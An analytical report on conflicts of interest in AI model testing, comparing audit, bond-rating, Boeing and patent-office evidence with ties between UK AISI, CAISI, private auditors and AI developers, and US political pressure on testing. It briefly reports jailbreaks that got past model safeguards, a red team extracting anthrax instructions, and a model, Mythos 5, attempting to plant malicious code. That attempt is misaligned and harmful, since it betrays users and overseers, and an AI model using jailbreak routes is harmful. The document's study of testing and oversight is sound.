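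Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reported that Coglianese and Giles, writing in *Science*, blamed auditors' failures on both economic incentives and "an unconscious bias" in the client's favor. Such a bias can lead an auditor to mislead a regulator unintentionally.

Bond ratings provide a natural experiment, a comparison created by outside events rather than by researchers. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until 1974. Researchers can compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bond before and after S&P also began charging issuers.

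*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

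That pattern fits a conflict of interest, but higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. More optimistic ratings from these agencies also predicted higher future profits. The proposed explanation is that companies share more private information with agencies they have hired.

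Both studies found that ratings rose, but they explain the rise differently. The increase was concentrated among bonds with more at stake, which suggests a conflict of interest, though private information might also matter most for those bonds. Bias alone does not easily explain why the ratings also became better at predicting default. Both explanations may be right, since closer ties could have given the agencies better information as well as a reason to be generous.

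### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated part of aircraft certification to the manufacturers under a program that Congress mandated. Some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, therefore acted for the regulator while working for the company.

After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee's staff found "inherent conflicts of interest" and several cases in which authorized representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the plane safer, according to Business Jet Traveler. One representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not report them to the FAA. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, as critical to safety. The staff concluded that this helped the company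 avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training, Good Morning America reported.

The FAA's own staff caught some problems, but its managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Ending the delegation would not have solved this, because these managers already worked for the government.

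The Boeing case is weaker causal evidence than the Gujarat trial because it has no comparison group of similar aircraft that the FAA certified without delegation. The report also came from the staff of the committee's Democratic majority. FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson told the committee in December 2019 that the system was not broken, though he conceded it could improve. Delegation also has a practical purpose, since a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone else. Congress later kept the program but passed bipartisan reforms to it.

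The case does show how dependence can affect an inspection before anyone writes a report. The FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which systems deserved attention, so the agency could overlook a danger even if no inspector falsified a result.

### Officials who move between regulator and industry

A future job can influence an official as much as a current fee. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examines more than a million decisions at the US patent office, where each examiner decides many applications and many examiners later join the firms that file them.

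Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. That could have an innocent explanation, such as an examiner's interest in a firm's technology, so the researchers also looked at firms near the examiner's future employer that did not later hire the examiner. Examiners were lenient towards these firms too, as one would expect if they wanted a job in the area and did not yet know who would offer it. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

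The patents were also weaker. They claimed broader rights and received fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. This makes it harder to argue that the examiners simply recognized better inventions.

Evidence from other agencies is less clear. Former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, filed 789 notices over five years saying they intended to represent outside companies before the agency. Such frequent moves create an opportunity for favors, but Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* noted that nobody had proved any exchange of favors there. An official might also impress a future employer by being skilled and strict.

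The patent study is also about people leaving government for industry, while much of the benefit of such moves comes from people joining government from industry. Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018) argues that governments should be able to hire top people from the private sector, and that companies will naturally want people with government experience. Banning all moves between the two would remove a source of bias but also shrink the pool of qualified people. A waiting period before an official can join a company under inspection would address the influence of a possible future job while still letting the regulator recruit from industry.

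### What carries over to AI testing

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so hiring honest and capable people is not enough to protect a test. Governments fund UK AISI and CAISI, so unlike the Gujarat auditors, neither is paid by the companies it tests. Private AI auditors may be closer to the Gujarat case, depending on who chooses and pays them.

State testers can still depend on a company for access. In the formula, L becomes the value of seeing future models before release, and p the chance that a developer withholds them after an unwelcome finding. Paying testers from public funds reduces neither. A legal right of access would reduce p, because the developer could no longer respond to a critical report by refusing the next test.

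Even compulsory audits can miss the worst cases. In each year of the trial, about 30 percent of the plants in the new system submitted no audit report, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for failing to do so. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were more likely to avoid reporting under the old system. Under a voluntary scheme, accurate reports on the models a developer shares may provide little information about the ones it withholds.

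Random assignment is also difficult with so few testers. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, while most countries have a single government testing body. Testers also need time to learn how a complicated model works. Duflo and colleagues suggested that assignments should last more than a year where inspectors need a long time to get to know a client. They thought reputation might keep inspectors more honest in a market with only a few of them, but warned that American experience showed this was not enough without oversight.

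The re-check is the hardest feature of the Gujarat experiment to copy in AI testing. In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. AI testers have one advantage in that a stored copy of a model does not change between visits, whereas a factory's emissions do. But a model's score also depends on the prompts, the software around the model and the grading. In the Network's pilot, Singapore and CAISI got results more than six points apart, though neither had a reason to mislead.

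If a second team finds a new jailbreak, the first team may still have been honest, because the second may have had more time or better luck. This weakens the threat of a penalty. If a re-check could prove only one false pass in four, re-checking 20 percent of reports would catch 5 percent of lies, and the expected penalty for lying in the example would fall from 200 back to 50.

Some parts of an AI test are easier to re-check. An independent team could rerun the same code on the same model and regrade a random sample of transcripts. That would catch invented scores and biased grading, but not a half-hearted search for weaknesses. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that might help, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI testing, a developer or another government could plant a known flaw in a test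 copy of a model. Missing one flaw would not prove much, but a tester who repeatedly missed flaws that others found would provide little reassurance.

Accurate reports also changed behavior in Gujarat mainly where the regulator imposed harsh penalties, which UK AISI and CAISI can't do.

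## Ties between AI testers and AI companies

There is no public evidence that a government tester has changed a result to please an AI company, but this is only mildly reassuring because hardly anyone repeats government AI tests. In the Gujarat trial, false readings came to light because independent teams repeated the measurements. The ties themselves are easier to find information about. Testers join from AI companies and leave to work for them, officials have owned stakes in these companies, and testing offices depend on them for models and sometimes for test questions.

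### Testers who come from developers

Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at CAISI, used to lead work at OpenAI on model alignment, which means getting models to do what their developers intend. He later became a trustee of the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and stepped down when he joined the government in 2024. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before she helped set up UK AISI.

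Leung left her full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. She is now the institute's vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The announcement mentions the fellowship but not her earlier job at OpenAI, although the OpenAI job matters more to anyone judging the institute's tests.

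Ties between AI testers and AI companies are not unusual. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that UK AISI's technical staff include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut to join. Others come from universities, safety organizations and the intelligence agencies.

A tester who used to work at an AI company might go easy on former colleagues. People trained at the same few companies may also share assumptions about which dangers matter and how to look for them, so they could miss the same things even if they are honest. Someone who left OpenAI unhappily might instead look harder for faults in its models than in Anthropic's. Politicians may also distrust a tester because of a former employer, regardless of what the tester does. The White House's dislike of Anthropic was one reported reason it removed Collin Burns from CAISI.

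Shares are a more concrete problem, because developers often pay employees partly in stock. Suppose a tester at UK AISI still owns £2 million of shares in a former employer. If a bad report lowers the shares' value by 5 percent, the tester loses £100,000, more than two-thirds of a year's pay at the top of the institute's advertised range.

A US criminal statute bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests unless they get a waiver. Ethics rules also generally keep new officials off matters involving a former employer for a year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, though an agency can allow exceptions. British civil servants must declare relevant interests to their department. The public learns little about individual testers under either system. UK AISI and CAISI could each publish a yearly count of technical staff who hold shares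 in a company under test, without naming anyone.

The findings so far don't suggest that testers protect the AI companies they used to work for. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. Its red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Still, finding gaps in every model doesn't show that testers tried equally hard on each one. Checking that would require knowing how many hours they spent on each developer's models, what flaws they found and the backgrounds of the people who did the work.

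### Testers and officials who leave for developers

CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025, soon after leaving the government. She led the office when it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no sign that she favored her future employer. But it took a study of more than a million decisions to detect that some American patent examiners favored firms that later hired them, and CAISI has completed far too few evaluations for a similar study.

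Several British politicians have made similar moves. Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI as prime minister, later took advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, and George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI, according to the Greek news site Dnews. The site also quotes Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, as saying that a company gains a huge advantage when someone brings it inside knowledge of such sensitive policy. Because none of these politicians tested models themselves, their moves matter more for what companies learn about a government's plans than for any effect on test results.

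The best-documented case is Matt Clifford, who advised two prime ministers on AI and wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, much of it involving AI. ARIA doesn't test models for release, but the case shows how British conflict-of-interest rules work in practice.

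Chris McDonald, the science minister, set out the timeline in a letter to the House of Commons science committee, which had called Clifford's double role "a clear conflict of interest". Officials learned of Clifford's plans on July 31 and agreed safeguards with him in August (McDonald, 2026). He was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and not use ARIA's information to help it. The public learned about the job on September 2. Four days later he decided to resign as ARIA's chair, saying he didn't want his new role to distract from its work. The Guardian described him as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, according to Stan (2026) in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*.

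The department then tightened the rules for the two months that Clifford would stay on while it looked for a successor. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions might appear to conflict with his duties at ARIA.

These rules are detailed, but they left him with an awkward pair of jobs. On October 24, two weeks before his transition period at ARIA ended, he publicly praised a new government biosecurity laboratory on Anthropic's behalf (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). Nothing suggests this broke the rules, since ARIA does not run the laboratory. But recusal works best when a conflict affects a small part of someone's job. The chair of an agency with so much AI research would often have to recuse himself,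 and other board members would still know who employed him.

### Investments

Ian Hogarth, the first chair of what became UK AISI, was a technology investor with stakes in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic, when Sunak's government appointed him in June 2023. He reportedly agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build the kind of models his team would study. Selling is a stronger safeguard than recusal because it removes the financial motive. Recusal would also have kept him out of every discussion of Anthropic, which would have made him of little use to the institute. But selling personal holdings doesn't necessarily remove stakes held through a venture fund, which an individual partner often can't sell.

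Selling shares in an AI company can be very expensive for an official. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $4 billion in mid-2023, and Dnews reports that a stock market listing could now value it at $2 trillion. At that valuation, an official who sold shares in 2023 would have given up a gain of several hundredfold, before accounting for dilution from later share issues. Few people would accept such terms now, so strict rules requiring officials to sell may mostly affect who applies for the job.

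The most prominent example in the United States is David Sacks, who decided policy rather than testing AI. Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's AI and crypto czar in 2025, and White House lawyers gave him waivers from the conflict-of-interest law. That November, the New York Times counted 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI among his holdings. Sacks rejected the newspaper's suggestion that his policies benefited him and his friends. Transformer named him, by then a former official, among those with influence over President Trump during the dispute about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

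Unlike the British safeguards, a waiver lets an official keep an investment and still make the decision it could influence. This can make sense when the holding is small or the official's knowledge is hard to replace. But the public has to trust the lawyers who granted the waiver, and they work for the same president as the official.

Other officials have past ties to investors. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office, among the leaders of a new group that coordinates AI policy. He used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and other AI companies. A past job like this is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than a current holding.

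Investments like these could affect which companies the government tests, how soon it acts on a finding, and whether it publishes the finding. They could not easily bias the score a CAISI engineer gives a model. The government's decisions are also harder to check than a score, because they involve political judgment and usually leave no transcript.

### Access that a company can withdraw

UK AISI has unusually good access to AI models, which it could lose. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but held back its public release, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. According to The Indian Express, the institute published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely. Much of its influence comes from being able to test models and publish findings sooner than almost anyone else.

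A tester who wanted to protect that access could spend less time on a troublesome model, choose a milder headline, or leave out the developer's name, all without falsifying anything. Some of these choices also have legitimate reasons. The New York Times journalist who wrote that report watched the institute's red team extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot, and the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot for safety reasons. Withholding the name gives attackers less help, but it also spares the company embarrassment, and a reader can't tell how much each reason affected the decision.

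There is no direct evidence that UK AISI softens its findings. Its reports include much that developers would not welcome, and it publicly described Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code. The 17-day loss of early access in September 2026 also does not look like punishment for a bad report, since the White House had asked for the delay.

The institute writes down its tasks and likely headline claims before a test. This provides some protection, because staff would have to depart from the plan to soften a conclusion. Outsiders could check for such departures if the institute published each plan with the results. Written plans would not protect against earlier decisions, such as agreeing not to test a particular risk, but a legal right of access would help with those.

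### Research agreements and the Biosecurity Lab's credits

Britain has signed agreements with the companies whose models the UK AI Security Institute tests. Its 2025 memorandum with Anthropic covered work with the institute and the possible use of Claude in public services, and a similar agreement with OpenAI covered investment in data centers. The institute has also expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind through a new memorandum. Joint research can help testers better understand how models work, but it also means that some staff may be writing a paper with a company's researchers while their colleagues look for faults in its product.

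The largest financial tie is to a different organization, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026. The lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in support, so the companies could contribute as much as two-thirds of the launch package. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which carries the government's description of the lab, says that OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

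The credits let the lab use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models without paying, and they cost the companies less than their face value if the normal price includes a profit. Unlike cash, they can't be used to hire a biologist or buy access to another company's model. They also encourage the lab's researchers to build their tools around the two companies' models, which would make it harder to switch when the credits run out.

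The lab's main job is not to test whether models are safe to release, so the credits can't directly influence UK AISI's scores. The institute gets separate public money from the same package, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. But the credits could still create a conflict indirectly. Suppose UK AISI finds that a new model gives too much help with dangerous biology, and the lab is using the same model to look for vaccines. Ministers would then have a new reason to want the model kept available.

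As safeguards, the government plans to make the lab an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. Having two large donors, plus help from Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research, also makes the lab less dependent on any one of them. It is too new to have produced any evidence of bias. The lab would be easier to trust if the government published the terms of the credits, particularly whether a company can cancel them after a dispute with UK AISI. An honest donor would lose nothing by agreeing not to cancel them over a dispute.

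### DualChem, a test built by a company that serves developers

A private company, Scale AI, also helps CAISI make its tests. Scale, which supplies data and testing services to governments and AI developers, signed a research agreement with the office in February 2025. The first benchmark from that work, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

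Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. The models typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Their judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although Scale's researchers had expected them to.

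These results reflect poorly on developers in general, so it is hard to argue that Scale designed the test to reassure the public. A bias towards one developer would be harder to detect. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025, and Scale's founder left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale has also sold training data to other leading developers. CAISI signed its agreement four months before the Meta deal, so a conflict check at signing could not have covered that stake.

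Scale could favor a client or part-owner by choosing questions that suit its models, or by letting the questions leak. Even a small leak would be hard to detect. A model that scores 50 percent on 600 questions has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/600) ≈ 0.020

or 2 percentage points. Suppose a developer saw 30 of the questions and trained its model to refuse them. The model would normally have answered about 15 of those correctly, so its score would fall by 2.5 points. It would look slightly less dangerous, but the change would be only a little larger than the standard error. The developer would need to see about 50 questions to move the score by two standard errors.

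There is no evidence that Scale has done any of this, and the arrangement includes some protection. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop the government chose chemistry as the subject and the company had kept the data away from models. He also said the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. But Scale wrote the questions and ran the models, and it hopes to build more tests for the government. CAISI could reduce the risk by adding a few hundred questions of its own that Scale never sees. If one developer's models did noticeably better or worse on Scale's questions than on CAISI's, CAISI would know which results to investigate. It could also require Scale to declare any change in ownership or major clients during the agreement.

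### Private auditors as an alternative

Some of the proposals for checking developers rely on private auditors in place of government testers. The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is the most prominent. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page that six companies signed voluntarily. Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

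- controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the findings

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. A developer can therefore choose its own auditor and will presumably pay for the audit, since the accord provides no other money. In the Gujarat trial, this arrangement produced many false reports.

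Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a large gap by not defining who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or limit the audit to risks the developer already manages well. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, and to have other professionals review their work. She discloses that her own company sells AI audits and could gain from stricter entry requirements. Her criticism is still right, because the accord wouldn't prevent a developer from hiring such a firm or narrowing the audit in this way.

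State lawmakers have tried to add some public control. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This protection could encourage careful work, but it could also lead developers to look for the most lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. The register would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not change who hires them. Illinois's SB 315, which also concerns outside audits, will have the same weakness if it leaves the hiring to developers, as audit laws usually do.

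Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to have outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the arrangement for AI companies, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt it. Evaluators who work at a company every day could see how it uses its models internally, months before UK AISI would normally get a version to test. But they could also come to depend on their hosts for information and goodwill, as the FAA depended on Boeing. Because the pledge is voluntary, each company can decide whom it admits and when the arrangement ends, unless it gives up those choices in a contract.

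| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer |
| SB 813, 2025 version | The developer, from organizations approved by the state | Probably the developer, through fees |
| AB 1405 | The client, from a state register | The client |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Probably the developer, from firms licensed by CAISI | Probably the developer |
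| Embedded evaluators | The host company, unless it gives up the choice | Not settled |

Evaluators can be paid in other ways. METR relies mainly on donations and has said that it doesn't take developers' money for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Donors can have interests too, so charitable funding doesn't automatically make a tester independent. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports that a UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a tie is less direct than a fee from the company under test.

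Private auditors have one advantage over government offices, which is that there could be many of them. A public body could then collect fees from all developers, assign auditors at random and re-check some of the auditors' work. The draft Great American AI Act comes closest to this arrangement because it would have CAISI license the auditors. It would only need to let CAISI assign them as well.

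### Why some ties may be worth accepting

The best argument against strict rules is that very few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model well. A tester has to understand how developers train models and which methods bring out their full abilities. Someone without that knowledge might have missed the tool-calling faults in the early version of o1, recorded a low score and concluded that the model was harmless. The most useful experience comes from working with unreleased models, and a handful of companies hold almost all of those models.

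Banning testers with ties to AI companies could replace a small risk of bias with a much larger risk of incompetence. Incompetent tests usually err in the developer's favor, because testers who miss a jailbreak report that the safeguards held. A company that wanted an easy test might therefore prefer an independent tester who lacked the skill to find problems.

A simple comparison shows how much bias it would take to change this. Let e be the share of serious flaws that an expert with ties finds, h the share of those that the expert hides, and u the share that an untied but less skilled tester finds. The expert still reports more if

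e(1 − h) > u

If an expert finds 80 percent of the flaws and a less skilled tester finds 40 percent, the expert would have to hide more than half of their findings before the public would be better off with the less skilled tester. An expert who hid 5 percent of their findings would still report 76 percent of the flaws.

These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out two important things. A biased expert would probably hide the worst flaws, since those matter most to the company. Trust also depends on more than the number of flaws reported, and if another government doesn't believe the expert, even an accurate report may have little effect on what it does.

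The need for expertise is still a strong enough reason not to ban hiring from developers. Under a ban, UK AISI would lose some of its most skilled people, and CAISI has so few staff that losing Christiano alone could hurt it. The need for expertise is a much weaker defense of other ties. A tester can understand OpenAI's models without owning shares in the company. CAISI does not need Scale to have sole control of a set of test questions, and auditors would be no less skilled if someone other than the developer chose them.

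Governments can also find skilled testers outside the AI companies. UK AISI has recruited from universities and intelligence agencies, and its staff gain experience with each model they test. An institute of its size can usually find someone other than a former OpenAI employee to lead a test of an OpenAI model. CAISI has fewer choices because its staff is much smaller. More staff would therefore make a testing office more independent as well as more capable.

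### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and doesn't exclude experts. For example, Transformer quotes a director at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and discloses that the organization is Transformer's main funder. Readers can take that into account when they consider Transformer's case for a stronger CAISI. But disclosure doesn't remove the motive for bias, and many readers don't know how much to discount a report because of a tie. Disclosure is most useful when someone else has the power to act on it. Clifford's department knew about his plans for a month and thought they were manageable, but the arrangement collapsed within days of becoming public.

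Recusal removes one person from one decision. It suits a tester who used to work for a developer, if colleagues can take over. It works badly for the head of an office, whose job involves every major developer, and for an office with only one expert in a field.

Requiring testers to sell their shares in AI companies seems reasonable because it removes a financial motive. Governments could make the requirement less of a deterrent by letting new staff reinvest the proceeds in a broad investment fund and delay the tax. The United States already allows this for many officials who have to sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest.

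Cooling-off periods are meant to stop officials from favouring a company that might later hire them. American law bars senior officials from contacting their old agency on behalf of others for a year. Britain can delay an official's move or restrict lobbying for up to two years. Bans on lobbying don't stop a tester from being lenient in the hope of a research job, because the tester can take the job without lobbying. A ban on joining a recently tested company would deal with that, but testers' knowledge would go out of date while they waited. At the pace UK AISI measured in early 2026, someone who spent a year away from frontier models would miss about two and a half doublings in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. A better compromise might be to require three to six months of paid leave before the move, and only for staff who had led tests of the company.

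The EU has stricter rules for the scientific panel that advises its AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Commission chooses panel members for their scientific expertise and independence from any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The panel can warn the AI Office about large-scale risks, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

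The panel's rules exclude more people than the British or American ones do, but this does less harm because panel members don't have to do all the testing. The AI Office can hire engineers with industry experience for the detailed work and ask the panel to check their conclusions. UK AISI could copy this by having a small outside group read a sample of transcripts and report whether the institute treated all developers alike.

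Even the EU's rules mainly cover individuals. They would not resolve a conflict of interest arising from model credits, a research partnership or the need for access, since a whole institute can't recuse itself from testing OpenAI's models. Agreements between institutes and companies need terms that address those ties, such as a promise to continue support after a critical report and a requirement to publish the agreement.

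## Political control over US testing

During 2026 CAISI lost two directors, took down an announcement about its agreements with developers and stopped issuing most of its public reports. Unnamed officials attribute much of this to the White House. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a test result. The pressure affected who ran the office, what it could publish and whether the government used its findings.

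Most of the events are on the record, but the explanations for them usually come from people who did not give their names.

| Event in 2026 | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Director Collin Burns leaves, April | He left within a week | The White House asked him to resign, perhaps because of its feud with Anthropic |
| Announcement disappears, May | The text is no longer on the official website | White House officials told CAISI to remove it |
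| Reports stop, June | The White House praised cooperation between agencies and gave no reason | The national cyber director and others ordered the halt |
| Restrictions on Mythos and Fable, June | The Commerce Department imposed them on June 12 and lifted them on June 30 | Officials were angry at how Anthropic responded to a jailbreak |
| Director Chris Fall leaves, July | He resigned after three months, and the administration gave no reason | – |
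| New reporting line, autumn | The White House did not answer questions about it | CAISI officials received a request to report informally to a White House office |

### Burns, the missing announcement and the halt to reports

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when Burns, a former researcher there, became director in April. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Burns held the job for four days. Some officials thought the dispute was the reason, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times.

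A conflict of interest could have been a better reason, since Burns would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer, and recusal works badly for the head of an office. But Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, stayed on as CAISI's head of AI safety. Because his past tie to Anthropic didn't disqualify him from senior work at CAISI, the feud is a more plausible explanation.

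Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over. On May 5 he announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement later disappeared from the website, but copies survive, and little in it looks sensitive. CAISI described itself as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI. It also said experts from other agencies could join its evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce.

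Officials may have objected to the claim to be the primary contact. Unnamed sources told the Journal that officials wanted the announcement removed until the White House finished drafting an executive order on testing. President Trump signed the order on June 2. It directs agencies to ask leading developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

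The following week, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, though it could continue testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to play a larger part in evaluation, and some officials saw the halt in publication as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded that "the entire administration is working closely together".

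The White House settled its voluntary testing framework in August, but the reports had still not resumed by November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. The original explanation was that the halt was needed while agencies carried out the order. A short pause would make sense while several agencies worked out who should test what, but the explanation became less convincing as the months passed.

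The halt also had exceptions. In July CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the second with UK AISI. CAISI was already publishing many reports on Chinese models because the AI Action Plan required it to, so the exceptions don't prove that officials chose to protect American companies. But foreign readers now have recent official reports on Chinese models and much less official information on the American models they are more likely to use.

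An earlier case at NIST suggests that officials can hold back a report without a direct order. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise that NIST helped organize, and found 139 ways around the safeguards. Meta's Llama, for example, gave out information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati. NIST never published the finished report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says people familiar with the report told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden too.

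### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to a limited group, but it has stronger safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in the time allowed (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's action the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that relied on voluntary testing.

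The two sides described the danger very differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a jailbreak that gave a Fable 5 user access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the flaw, though it also sells its own models. Amazon would not discuss what it had told the government.

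Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

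Officials and people close to Anthropic also disagreed about how the company had behaved, though their accounts do not help establish how dangerous the jailbreak was. An unnamed senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said it had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The official said the company had claimed its chief executive was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The source denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

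The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious use of its models, to search for security problems and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models.

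The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* noted that other explanations had weaker support. Anonymous sources said officials feared a China-linked group would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos. Some outlets attributed the government's reversal to industry criticism and worry about foreign competitors, but that was their own analysis.

### Who tested, who was in the room and who decided

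Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private companies and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of hacking tasks. CAISI also seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline.

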